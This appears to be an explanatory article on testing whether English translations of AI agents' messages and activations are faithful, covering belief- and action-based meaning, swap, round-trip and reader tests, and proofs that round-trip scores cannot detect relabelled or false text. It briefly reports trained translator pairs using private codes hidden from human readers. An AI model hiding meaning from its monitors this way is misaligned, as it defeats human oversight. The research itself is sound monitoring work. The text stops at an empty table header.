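# Testing whether natural-language translations of AI agents' messages are faithful

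## What a faithful translation of an agent's message would be

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions toward a goal. Developers often set several agents to work on one task, and the agents exchange messages as they work. For example, one agent might draw up a plan and another carry it out, or one might search documents and another write the answer. Most of these messages are in English or another human language, so people can read them in the log. For messages in forms that people cannot read, researchers build translators, which are methods that turn a message into ordinary English. A translator can produce fluent English that misreports the message, and the person relying on it cannot detect the error by reading the translation.

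In the simplest case, a sender has some information about its situation and produces a message, and a receiver acts on that message and on whatever it can observe for itself. A translation of the message is faithful if its claims, read in their ordinary sense, match what the original conveys, without important additions or omissions. The hard part is establishing what the original conveys, because nobody ever decided what many agent messages should mean.

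### Messages that people cannot read

An emergent code is a system of signals that agents develop while training on a shared task, without being taught a human language. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) studies codes from a picture game. One neural network receives a photograph and sends a message of six symbols, each from a set of 64. A second network receives the message and must pick the photograph out of ten. Training adjusts both networks to make correct picks more likely, and the symbols come to mean whatever helps them do this. There are about 69 billion possible messages, too many for a translator to examine how the networks use each one.

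Language models can also settle on a code without further training, by playing such a game many times and keeping notes. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents communicate about eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. One sender recorded its code in its private notebook, a key that a translator can seldom count on finding. It wrote "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square", so its message "A D" meant a red circle.

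Compressed text still consists of written characters, but a model has condensed it for another model to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instructed models to drop the grammar of any single language and use whatever words and symbols packed in the most information. One of their examples is a long Chinese court judgment about the sale of a home. One line of the compressed version begins with a date, followed by "π&Δ1 sign K for", a house emoji and the terms of the sale. Here π is the buyer, Δ1 the developer and K a contract. A patient reader can work out that line, but a full page that mixes Chinese legal terms with English abbreviations and emoji is much harder to read.

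A latent message consists of vectors, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes before it produces any text. Agents can exchange these vectors directly, without any words that a person could read. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes three main kinds of content. An embedding is the vector that represents a token (a word or piece of a word) where it enters the model. A hidden state is the vector for a token as it leaves one of the model's layers, after the model has taken the surrounding text into account. The key-value cache is a larger store of vectors, covering every token at every layer, which the model uses to generate the next token. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents a system in which one agent passes a sequence of hidden states to a second agent, which acts on them. A separately trained model can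 shorten the sequence first.

Much of the recent work on translation deals with activations rather than latent messages. An activation is the vector inside a neural network at one layer and one position in the text. The model's later layers use it, and it need not be sent to another agent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) translates such activations into English paragraphs. This work is relevant to messages because a hidden state sent as a message is also an activation. But a message has a receiver whose behavior an experimenter can observe separately, which an activation that stays inside one model lacks, so evidence from activations does not fully carry over to messages.

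### Why there is no answer key

Someone testing a German-to-English translation system can normally use parallel text and bilingual people. Parallel text pairs German sentences with English translations written by people, and a program can score the system's output against those translations. For *HalOmi* (2023), a collection of translations with errors marked by hand, the researchers hired two professional translators for each language, each of whom had to pass a qualification test. The guidelines told them to treat a word as hallucinated when nothing in the source corresponded to it, which only someone who can read the source can judge.

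Neither resource exists for an emergent code or a latent message. The networks develop the code while training together, and no person has learned it. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), an early attempt to translate the message vectors of trained agents, points out that there are no bilingual speakers and so no natural source of parallel data.

An obvious substitute is to collect what people say in the same situation. In Levy and colleagues' picture game, each photograph comes with five human-written captions, and they score a translated message by its similarity to the closest one. This is a sensible use of the available data, but the captions describe the photograph, and the message may describe something else in it. Suppose the photograph shows a giraffe beside a tree, and the sender's six symbols encode a tall shape against a bright background, which is enough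 to find the right picture among ten. The translation "a giraffe eating leaves" would match the captions well but misreport the message. A translator that had learned to write likely captions would score well for the same reason.

Andreas and colleagues argue more generally that even an agent that had to speak English might choose to say something different from what a human would say in its place. For example, two agents steering cars toward the same crossing could report their coordinates at every step, or announce only when they enter and leave the crossing. Pairing a message with the human remark from the same moment can therefore match two utterances that served different purposes.

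Compressed text partly avoids the problem. When a model has compressed an existing document, a checker can compare the translation with the original. If an agent composed its thoughts directly in the shorthand, there would be no original.

A translation of an agent's message can make sense in English and still be wrong. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), a study of how to learn an unknown language by experiment, names this danger after the apocryphal story of Captain Cook's expedition, which asked for the name of an animal and wrote down the answer without being able to check what question the informant had understood. A translator can give a word the wrong meaning and never notice, because every later sentence that uses it still sounds reasonable. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* argues that watching alone never rules this out, and that a translator has to construct situations in which rival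 readings of a word predict different things.

Plausibility may be better evidence of faithfulness across large bodies of text. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) argues that a badly wrong translator would eventually produce accounts that don't fit together, so millions of fluent translations that stayed consistent with one another over time would be a good sign. Because this argument requires many translations and concerns the translator as a whole, it provides little assurance about the translation of a single message. It also seems weaker for a translator built on a language model, which has been trained extensively to write consistent English whatever its input.

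### Meaning as belief and meaning as action

Without an answer key, a test needs another standard for what a message means. Andreas and colleagues base theirs on the world that the agents share. The sender's messages and a human's sentences both occur in situations and affect whoever receives them, so a translator that cannot compare the words can still compare their effects.

They describe two accounts of meaning. On the belief-based account, which they call semantic, a message means the belief it produces about the sender's situation. "Belief" here means a probability for each situation the sender might be in, given the message and what the receiver can already see, or p(sender's situation | message, receiver's view). A rational receiver would work out these probabilities by starting from how likely each situation was beforehand and giving more weight to those in which the sender tends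 to send this message. An observer can describe the agent this way even if it doesn't explicitly carry out the calculation.

The notebook code shows why the receiver's view belongs in the definition. "A D" means a red circle but doesn't specify its size, so by itself it fits both the small red circle and the large one. In that game, however, the receiver sees only four candidates in each round. If the small red circle is among them and the large one is not, "A D" is enough for the receiver to identify the object. On this account, a message and its translation have the same meaning only if they lead to the same belief in every context where the message occurs.

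On the action-based account, which Andreas and colleagues call pragmatic, a message's meaning is the behaviour it produces in the receiver, written p(receiver's action | message, receiver's view). Two messages that always lead the receiver to do the same thing have the same meaning, even if the receiver would believe different things on hearing them.

The two accounts usually agree, since agents that are well informed tend to act well. Andreas and colleagues built a small example in which the accounts disagree. It has three shapes: a large shape with few sides, a large hexagon, and a small shape that also has many sides. The sender's language has a separate word for each shape, while the receiver's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The game secretly assigns one shape to the sender, who describes it. The receiver must then pull the lever, marked "large" or "small", that matches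 the shape's size. Two players who both speak the sender's language can win every time. Two who both speak the receiver's language win at best two times in three, because "many" covers one large shape and one small one.

Now the sender's shape is the hexagon, and a translator has to put the word "hexagon" into the receiver's language. If all three shapes were equally likely to begin with, the two choices have these effects:

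| Translation of "hexagon" | What the receiver believes | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | The shape is the hexagon or the small many-sided shape, with equal probability | Has to guess, and pulls the right lever half the time |
| "few" | The shape is certainly the one with few sides, which is false | Pulls "large", which is right |

The belief-based account selects "many", which leaves the receiver unsure which of two shapes is meant but gives the correct shape a probability of one half, whereas "few" gives it zero. The action-based account selects "few" because it is the only word that guarantees the receiver chooses the right lever. A receiver would therefore play better by relying on "few", even though it is the false translation.

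A person reading the log would see "few" followed by a correct pull of the lever, and would have no reason to doubt "few". The harm would appear when something else depended on the belief. For example, if the next round had levers for number of sides instead of size, the receiver that had heard "few" would pull the wrong one.

Andreas and colleagues accept that the action-based account would be the natural choice if the only goal were for humans and agents to work together effectively. But they also want to help people form true beliefs about what a system is doing, so they build their translator on the belief-based account. It chooses the English phrase that produces the belief closest to the one the original message produces, by a statistical measure of distance. The same reasoning applies to anyone who translates agents' messages to supervise them, because a supervisor who reads "few"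 forms a false belief even when the agents succeed.

### Three ways to be unfaithful

"Many" is true of the hexagon but omits some of the information in the original word. This omission was unavoidable because the receiver's language has only two words, but a translator into English can omit things too. In the compressed court judgment, the appeal court upheld the outcome but replaced the lower court's legal ground for holding several parties jointly liable. Translating this as "The court rejected the appeal" would be accurate but would leave out the change of legal ground. Whether that omission is important depends on the reader, since a lawyer with a similar case would certainly care about it but the buyer may not.

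A false addition is a claim in the translation that has no basis in the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work on activations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, gives an example. A model was processing a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, and the English description of one of its activations attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text, where it never appeared. Anyone who has the couplet can catch this error. Anthropic notes that an invented claim about the model's internal reasoning is harder to verify, because there is no text to check it against.

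A translation can also get the gist right but the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe passages that mention a historical dynasty, where the translation of an activation names a particular king of that dynasty who does not appear in the passage. Such an error is more misleading than one that gets the topic wrong, because a reader who checks the topic and finds that it fits may trust the rest. Researchers use the word "confabulation" for fluent claims that are not true of the thing translated, including both the white jacket and the wrong king.

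How bad these faults are depends on how people use the translation. Someone skimming hundreds of messages for their general subject can tolerate a translation that names the wrong king. If the message is an instruction to transfer money, a wrong account number makes the translation worthless, even if the gist is right.

### Three tests

The swap test replaces the original message with its translation and compares how the receiver acts on each. It judges faithfulness by the action-based account of meaning, so the false word "few" would pass in the lever game. If the receiver cannot take English as input, the test needs another step to convert the translation into a form the receiver accepts.

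The round-trip test turns the translation back into the original format and measures how close the result is to the original. For an activation, one model writes the English description and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The test is attractive because nobody has to know beforehand what the vector means. It measures how much of the original the second model can recover from the text, so it doesn't directly test either account of meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that this objective doesn't force the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

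The reader test gives a person or a model only the translation and checks whether that reader can tell what situation the sender was in, pick out true claims about it, or predict what an agent will do. It tests faithfulness under the belief-based account. Even a question about future behaviour tests what the reader believes about the agent and doesn't measure how the receiver itself responds to the message. Andreas and colleagues used an early version in which a listener received a translated message and two possible situations, and had to say which one the sender had been in. If the two options were the hexagon and the few-sided shape, a listener who had heard "few" would choose wrongly every time.

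## What can be proved about each test

Most of what researchers know about the three tests comes from experiments, but a few proofs show when a translation that does well on one test must also do well on another. Andreas and colleagues proved that a translation that preserves the receiver's belief lowers the receiver's task performance only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a translator's round-trip score can stay exactly the same when its text changes from true to misleading.

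### The belief-matching score

Let s be the sender's situation, v what the receiver can see for itself, m the original message and t a candidate translation. Bayes' rule gives the receiver's belief after it gets m:

β(s | m, v) = p(m | s) p(s, v) / Σ p(m | s′) p(s′, v)

Here p(s, v) is how often the situation and the view occur together, before anyone has sent anything, and p(m | s) is how often the sender sends m in situation s. The sum runs over every situation s′ the sender might be in and makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief after the translation has the same form, but with p(m | s) replaced by p(t | s), which is how often people use the phrase t in situation s.

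Andreas and colleagues compare the two beliefs by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ β(s | m, v) ln [ β(s | m, v) / β(s | t, v) ]

The sum runs over the situations s. The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. It is infinite if the translation rules out a situation that the original leaves open. In the lever game, translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a divergence of 0.69, and translating it as "few" gives an infinite divergence.

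A phrase might match the original for one view and not for another, so the final score is an average over situations and views:

q(m, t) = Σ p(s, v | m, t) × KL

The weight p(s, v | m, t) is the probability of a situation s and view v, given that the agent would send m and a person would say t there. The translator picks the phrase with the lowest q.

A small example shows the calculation. A sender inspects a machine part, which is either cracked or sound, and the receiver knows only whether the machine is old or new. Half the machines are old. Half the parts in old machines are cracked, compared with one in ten in new machines. The sender has learned to send the symbol K for 90% of cracked parts and 10% of sound ones. The translator has three English phrases to choose from:

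| Message | How often the speaker uses it for a cracked part | How often for a sound part | Belief in a crack, old machine | Belief in a crack, new machine | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (original) | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "It's cracked" | 60% | 15% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| "It may be cracked" | 30% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| "It's fine" | 10% | 65% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.44 |

For "It's cracked", the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.0367 on an old machine and 0.0800 on a new one. Old machines get 80.4% of the weight, because K and "It's cracked" both occur mostly where cracks are common, so the weighted average is 0.045. The translator chooses "It's cracked" because it is the closest phrase available, although it is slightly weaker evidence of a crack than K.

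Real games have too many situations to compute these sums exactly, so Andreas and colleagues estimate q by sampling. They draw pairs of situations and views, add other situations that the receiver could not have ruled out, and average the divergence over the sample. They use a model fitted to human descriptions and game transcripts to estimate how people use each phrase. Their theorem applies to the exact q, so a poor estimate weakens the guarantee.

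### What a close belief guarantees

The theorem applies to a game in which the sender sends one message, the receiver takes one action, and the players get a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the situation, the receiver's view and the action. A rational receiver takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. Andreas and colleagues proved that if q is at most D, replacing the original message with the translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D).

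The proof first converts the divergence into a simpler distance, the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between two beliefs in the probability of any event. For "It's cracked" on an old machine, δ is 0.1, because the probability of a crack falls from 0.9 to 0.8. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, 2δ² is at most the KL divergence. The average of 2δ² over the receiver's possible views is therefore at most D. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the average of δ is at most √(D/2).

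The rest of the proof converts this distance into reward. For any fixed action, the expected rewards under two beliefs differ by at most δ, because the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Let u be the best action under the original belief and u′ the best action under the translation's belief. Then:

- Moving from the original belief to the translation's belief lowers the expected reward of u by at most δ.
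- Under the translation's belief, u′ is at least as good as u.
- Moving back to the original belief lowers the expected reward of u′ by at most δ.

The original belief is the accurate one because it reflects how the sender uses the message. Under that belief, a receiver that takes u′ loses at most 2δ compared with one that takes u. The average loss is therefore at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

A q of 0.005 allows a loss of up to 0.1, and a q of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 0.2. When q is 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 1, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1.

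Losses of this size can happen. Suppose the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The original message makes the receiver 60% sure of a crack, and the translation makes it very slightly less than 50% sure. The receiver now leaves the part alone instead of repairing it, and its chance of being right falls from 60% to 40%. The divergence is just over 0.02 and the loss is 0.2, almost exactly the theorem's limit. If the original had made the receiver certain of a crack, the same translation would have made it lose the whole reward, at a divergence of about 0.69. A statistics paper, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), lists inequalities that are sharper than Pinsker's when the divergence is 2 or more. They don't help here, because the receiver can already lose everything at 0.69.

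The loss can also be far below the limit. In the machine example, suppose the receiver gets a reward of 1 for repairing a cracked part or leaving a sound one alone, and 0 otherwise. After "It's cracked", it repairs parts in old machines, just as it would after K. It leaves parts in new machines alone, but after K, repairing them and leaving them alone have the same expected reward. The translation therefore causes no loss, although the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.30.

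### What the guarantee assumes

The receiver has to update its belief by Bayes' rule and know accurately how speakers use the message. In support of this, Andreas and colleagues cite earlier work that successfully modelled people and suitably trained networks as Bayesian reasoners. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs from information in the prompt, but did far better when they could reason and run code.

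The receiver also has to act on its belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares agents' actions with beliefs decoded by probes, small models trained to read information from a network. The gap is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action for its decoded belief, given the preferences the researchers inferred. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 before the agent reasoned and 0.268 afterwards. It was slightly larger, 0.514 and 0.288, on the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct, so decoding errors probably don't explain it. A real receiver could therefore get nearly the right belief from a translation and still do worse than the theorem allows.

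It may not be necessary to assume perfect rationality. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that it can be useful to attribute beliefs to an agent even if it doesn't exactly maximise any reward, and describes a broader class of agents whose choices can vary at random. If such a receiver acts only on its belief and its view, two messages that produce identical beliefs will still produce the same actions with the same probabilities. The √(2D) limit for nearly identical beliefs does not carry over to these agents, because its proof assumes that u′ is the best action under the translation's belief.

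The score q compares only beliefs about the sender's situation, so it would not detect a receiver's reaction to the wording itself. For example, a language model might follow an English sentence that sounds like an order more readily than a vector with the same content.

Real exchanges between agents also tend to be longer than one message and one action. One misunderstanding can then put the agents in situations they would not otherwise have reached, and a limit on the loss from a single message doesn't cover the losses that follow. Andreas and colleagues offer the theorem as intuition about idealised games and test their translator separately on tasks that don't meet its conditions.

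The published proof also assumes, without stating it, that two different averages are interchangeable. The average in q gives most weight to views where the agent would send m and a person would also say t, but the reward depends on the views where the agent actually sends m, whatever people would say there. In the machine example the difference is small: averaging over the cases where the sender actually sends K gives 0.048 instead of 0.045. But a phrase could badly mislead the receiver in situations where people hardly ever use it, and q would give those situations almost no weight. Averaging the divergence over the cases where the agent sends m removes the need for this assumption, and the rest of the proof works unchanged.

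### Good results do not prove a true belief

A low q limits the loss of reward, but a small loss of reward does not imply a low q. In the repair game, translating K as "It may be cracked" does not reduce the receiver's reward. On an old machine, the receiver repairs the part whether it gets K or the translation, because the chance of a crack is above one half either way. Yet the translation lowers its belief that the part is cracked from 90% to 60%, and q is 0.26. The false word "few" in the lever game is a more extreme example, since it leads to the right action through a belief that is certainly wrong.

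More varied tasks make such errors easier to detect. If a translation gives a rational receiver a belief that differs even slightly from the one the original gives, there is some decision in which the receiver would act differently. Suppose a repair is worthwhile only when the chance of a crack is above 70%. On an old machine, the receiver would then order a repair after K but not after "It may be cracked". A swap experiment normally uses one task, so it can detect a change of belief only when the change alters the best action in that task.

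### Finding the matching human strategy

People may communicate in several ways in the same game, and perhaps only a few of them communicate as the agent does. The second result of Andreas and colleagues shows that belief matching can still find the right phrases. Suppose that each group of people uses its own strategy and that no two strategies share any messages. If each of the agent's messages has an exact counterpart, with q equal to zero, in one strategy and none in the others, the translator will choose only phrases from the matching strategy. This follows because the translator picks the phrase with the lowest q, and q cannot be negative.

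For example, suppose a sender has to indicate one of two colours, and the agent has learned a signal that means "the lighter one". Most people in the data name the hue, as in "the blue one", and only a few mention lightness. A conventional translation method picks the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends its signal, so it may well return a hue word. Belief matching returns "the lighter one", however rare that phrase is, because it produces the same belief as the signal for any pair of colours.

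The requirement that strategies share no messages often holds naturally, according to Andreas and colleagues. For example, drivers who give their position on a map use different words from drivers who describe it relative to something else. The requirement can also be weakened to let strategies share messages, as long as they never use the same one in the same situation. The translator then recovers a mixture of human strategies that varies with the context.

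The result requires that someone in the data plays the way the agent does. If nobody does, the translator still returns the nearest phrase on its list, and the user can tell that the match is poor only from a high q. The lists in the experiments were short. In a game about pictures of birds, for example, the translator could choose only from the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in people's descriptions.

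### Relabelling leaves the round trip unchanged

The belief-matching score requires a model of how people use each phrase, and the round-trip test is much easier to run because it does not. Denamganaï proved that the round-trip test cannot establish what a reader will learn from the text because it lacks such a model.

The proof concerns natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the pairs of models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to translate activations. The verbalizer, V, writes the text, and the reconstructor, R, rebuilds the activation from it. Denamganaï defines a reconstruction score as any number that depends on the two models only through their combined mapping from each activation to its rebuilt version. The usual one is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 if every rebuilt activation is perfect and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always returning the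 average activation.

Now take any consistent relabelling σ, which replaces each text with a different one and never gives two texts the same replacement. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it with the reverse relabelling, σ⁻¹, before it reads the text. The new round trip is

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where the symbol ∘ means "applied after". The two relabellings cancel, so every activation comes back exactly as before, and no reconstruction score can change.

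Two words are enough to see the effect. Suppose an activation is a single number, equal to 1 when a model is about to comply with a request and −1 when it is about to refuse, and each happens half the time. The original pair describes them correctly and rebuilds each number with a small error. In the relabelled pair, the two words have changed places:

| Activation | Text from the original pair | Rebuilt number | Text from the relabelled pair | Rebuilt number |
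|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about to comply) | "comply" | 0.9 | "refuse" | 0.9 |
| −1 (about to refuse) | "refuse" | −0.9 | "comply" | −0.9 |

Both pairs have an FVE of 0.99, but a person predicting what the model will do is right every time with the original text and wrong every time with the relabelled text.

Denamganaï's companion result is that giving the relabelled text to an ordinary reader has the same effect as giving the original text to a reader who has the meanings of the words mixed up in the same way. How well a translation informs someone therefore depends on whether the translator and the reader agree on what words mean, and no reconstruction score can guarantee that they do. The proof also allows a relabelling that assigns texts at random, in which case the reader could do no better than with a text about something else.

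*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) had already proved a similar result for CycleGAN, a method that translates between two kinds of images, such as MR and CT scans, without matched examples. CycleGAN training combines a round-trip test with a check that the translated images, as a collection, look like real images of the target kind. If the original images can be rearranged without changing how common each kind of image is, combining a perfect translator with that rearrangement gives an unwanted translator that also scores perfectly. The paper also showed experimentally that neural networks can learn such translators.

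Their result suggests that checking whether translations look normal would not always detect a relabelling. In the two-word example, each word appears half the time before and after the swap, so counting the words would not detect it. But if the model complied 90% of the time, the relabelled translator would report refusals 90% of the time, and somebody might notice. A richer language probably allows fewer undetectable swaps. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* proves, for two simplified models of language, that translation errors become rarer as the language grows more complex and as the two languages have more common ground.

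A complete swap of meanings is unlikely in a trained NLA, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start training from English summaries and penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Denamganaï accepts that higher reconstruction scores might correlate with more informative text among the NLAs that training produces. The proof shows only that the score alone cannot establish this. The proof also requires a reconstructor that undoes the relabelling, so it doesn't cover a test with a reconstructor that never trained with that verbalizer.

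A description can score well while containing false claims, even without wholesale relabelling. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a description with two parts. One part lists the apologetic words that trigger an activation, and the other explains the activation as the model's choice to deliver bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to identify the activation. Someone could then delete the explanation, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score. If the explanation does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on how its wording changes the rebuilt vector, not on whether the claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) argues that training likewise does not favour a true claim over a false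 one that gives the same reconstruction. It also reports that some trained pairs used private codes, which are false wording that the reconstructor depends on.

Denamganaï suspects that the problem is more general but has not proved it. The conjecture is that round-trip training rewards text for distinguishing one activation from another, but not for distinguishing a true account of an activation from a similar false one. Two accounts that differ in one claim have almost the same wording, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to wording will return almost the same vector for both. The strongest version of the conjecture is that nearly every optimal NLA must have this weakness. Denamganaï acknowledges that this version is probably false, because in some settings the true account could also happen to give the best reconstruction.

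### A translation cannot add information about its source

A different theorem, the data-processing inequality from information theory, limits what a translation can contain, however good the translator is. It states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Information here means mutual information, written I(Y; Z), which is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

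Denamganaï applies it to the translation of activations. Let T be the transcript up to the point where the activation h occurs, Z the English translation of h, and Y a fact that the transcript settles, such as whether the user has asked about trademarks. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone has seen any evidence. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

The verbalizer reads only the activation, so its text can carry no more information about Y than the activation does. The model computes the activation from the transcript using its weights, which are numbers fixed in training that don't depend on this conversation. The activation therefore carries no more information about Y than the transcript, which fully determines Y. A reader who already has the transcript learns nothing more about Y from the translation.

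For example, suppose users ask about trademarks in half of all conversations, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. If the activation keeps only a signal that gives the right answer 80% of the time, it carries about 0.28 bits. If the translator then misreports that signal one time in ten, the text is right 74% of the time and carries about 0.17 bits. A better translator could approach but not exceed 0.28 bits.

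Similarly, if an activation retains which dynasty a passage is about but not which king, any king named in the translation is a guess. The guess may be good, because a language model learns which kings are mentioned most often, but the activation doesn't contain the information needed to confirm it.

The same theorem implies that a translation made only from a message between agents cannot contain more information about the sender's situation than the message does. If the translator also sees the sender's surroundings, the theorem no longer applies, and the translation may contain true statements that were not in the message. A reader could then use the translation to answer questions about the situation correctly while learning little about what the sender communicated.

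The theorem limits how much information a translation can contain, but not how easily someone can use it. A person can get more from an English sentence than from a list of thousands of numbers, even though the list contains at least as much information. Denamganaï notes that readers with limited computing power can find a fact easier to extract from a translation than from the activation.

The transcript is also a ceiling only for facts that can be determined from it. Whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer depends on the model's weights as well as the conversation. Someone who knew the weights and had unlimited computing power could work out every activation from the transcript, so seeing the activations would tell them nothing new. For everyone else, activations can reveal facts that the transcript does not, such as a tendency the model acquired in training, and these are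 the facts people most need translated.

### Which results carry over from one test to another

The table compares three kinds of success. A translation may lead the receiver to the same belief as the original would, lead it to the same action, or allow a perfect reconstruction of the original message or activation.

| If this is equal | must this be equal too? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Action | Yes, for a receiver that acts only on its belief and its view and breaks ties consistently |
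| Action | Belief | No, unless the actions agree in every possible decision |
| Reconstruction | Belief | No, for anyone who reads the text |
| Reconstruction | Action | Yes, if the receiver gets the rebuilt message; no, if it reads the text |
| Belief | Reconstruction | No |
| Action | Reconstruction | No |

If the reconstruction is perfect, the receiver will act the same way, because it gets exactly the same message. This doesn't show that the English is faithful, since the relabelled pair would pass equally well. The guarantee also doesn't extend to imperfect reconstructions. Suppose a message consists of two numbers, one for the topic and one for whether the receiver should stop, and the topic accounts for 99% of the variance. A reconstruction that restores the topic but always returns the average for the other number has an FVE of 0.99, yet the receiver can no longer tell when to stop.

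A translation can give a listener the same belief as the original message without containing enough information to reconstruct that message, because different messages can have the same meaning. Andreas and colleagues added random noise to the messages while training their agents, so the vector received varied even when the sender meant the same thing. An English phrase could convey that meaning faithfully without recording the noise, but it would score lower on a round-trip test because of the omission.

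## Swap experiments: does the receiver act the same on the translation?

A translation that leaves out the noise in a message should still pass a swap test, because the noise has little effect on what the receiver does. Of the three tests, only the swap test involves the agent the message was meant for. Strict versions, in which an agent receives an English translation of a message that people cannot read, are rare. Most existing experiments translate between human languages, translate from English into the agents' code, or work on activations inside a single model.

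### Running a swap

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record an episode in which the receiver gets the sender's message, and save everything else the receiver has at that point, including its instructions, its memory and what it can see.
2. Translate the message into English.
3. Restart the receiver from the saved state with the translation in place of the message. Keep everything else the same, including the model's weights and the settings that control how it generates text.
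4. Compare what the receiver does with what it did on the original message in the same episode.
5. Repeat this over many episodes, and compare the average reward as well.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), an audit of agents that exchange latent messages, argues that a receiver has demonstrably used a message's information only when changing the message changes what the receiver does. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) shows how to keep the receiver's starting point the same when the messages are text. The receiver first solves a problem alone. Its next prompt contains the problem, its earlier reasoning and answer, and a message from another agent. Only the message differs between conditions. The prompt also tells the receiver to change its answer only if it finds a concrete error or better evidence. This instruction probably makes it easier for a bad translation to pass a swap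 test, because a receiver that seldom changes its answer will give the same one after almost any message.

The comparison has to be made within each episode because averages can hide changes. Suppose a translation makes the receiver fail in ten episodes where it had succeeded, and succeed in ten where it had failed. The average reward stays the same, although the receiver acted differently in at least 20 episodes. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* likewise warns that a difference in task accuracy cannot by itself show whether a latent message transferred any information.

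A receiver may act differently on two runs with the same message, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If it takes one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two runs agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Even a perfect translation would then lead to the same action as the original in only 68% of episodes. Experimenters can measure this baseline by running the receiver twice on the original message. They can also remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next token.

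Predicting how the receiver's action should change is more informative than counting changes. The agents in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) would suit such a test. They are diffusion language models, which write by filling in a masked text over several passes. Each agent has its own private context and sends the others only a latent message of four vectors of 128 numbers. An experimenter could give the sender a different fact, leave the receiver's context unchanged, and check whether the receiver's answer now matches the new fact. If the answer changed to something else, the message had an effect, but not the one expected from its content. To test a translation, the experimenter would check whether the answer matches the fact stated in the English.

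In a long task, the experimenter also has to decide how many messages to replace. Replacing one message and recording the next action gives the clearest evidence about that translation, because everything before it is the same in the original run and the swapped run. Replacing every message also captures misunderstandings that build up. But once the receiver has acted differently, the two runs are in different situations, and it is hard to tell which translation caused a later difference.

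### When the receiver cannot read English

A receiver built on a language model can take the translation as part of its prompt. It converts the words into its own embeddings, as Liu describes, just as it does with any other text. A network that has only ever received vectors or arbitrary symbols cannot use an English sentence, so the experimenter needs another translator to convert the sentence back:

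original message → English → rebuilt message → receiver

The swap now tests two translators at once. If each preserves the important content 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, that content reaches the receiver intact 81% of the time. The result doesn't show which translator made the errors.

A false translation can also pass the test if experimenters train the two translators together. The second may learn to undo the mistakes of the first, as in the relabelled pair that used "refuse" for "comply", and the receiver would then act exactly as it did on the original message. To avoid this, experimenters can train the second translator on sentences written by people, without showing it any output from the first. They can also test it separately by converting sentences whose content they know and checking that the receiver acts accordingly.

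Andreas and colleagues ran an early experiment with this kind of receiver, using a driving game. Two cars must each get from a random starting point to a random goal without colliding. Neither driver can see the other car, so they exchange messages. The trained agents send vectors of 64 numbers. To learn what people would say, the researchers recruited pairs of workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected close to 400 games with more than 2,000 messages, and set aside 100 games for testing.

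In the test, a trained agent drove one car and a recording of a human player controlled the other, repeating the person's moves and messages whatever the agent did. A translator converted each English message into a vector for the agent. The experiment covers only the second half of the chain above, from English to the agents' code. A person who wants to read the agents' messages needs the first half, which Andreas and colleagues tested separately by having a listener guess the sender's situation. Their belief-matching score applies in both directions, but its KL divergence depends on which message comes first, so a good result in one direction does not guarantee one in the other.

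The experiment compared three translators. The belief-based translator picks the vector with the best belief-matching score. The direct one, which follows the conventional method, picks the vector that agents are most likely to send in situations where people use the phrase. The random one picks at random from the vectors that the agents sent during training.

| Players | Reward | Completion rate |
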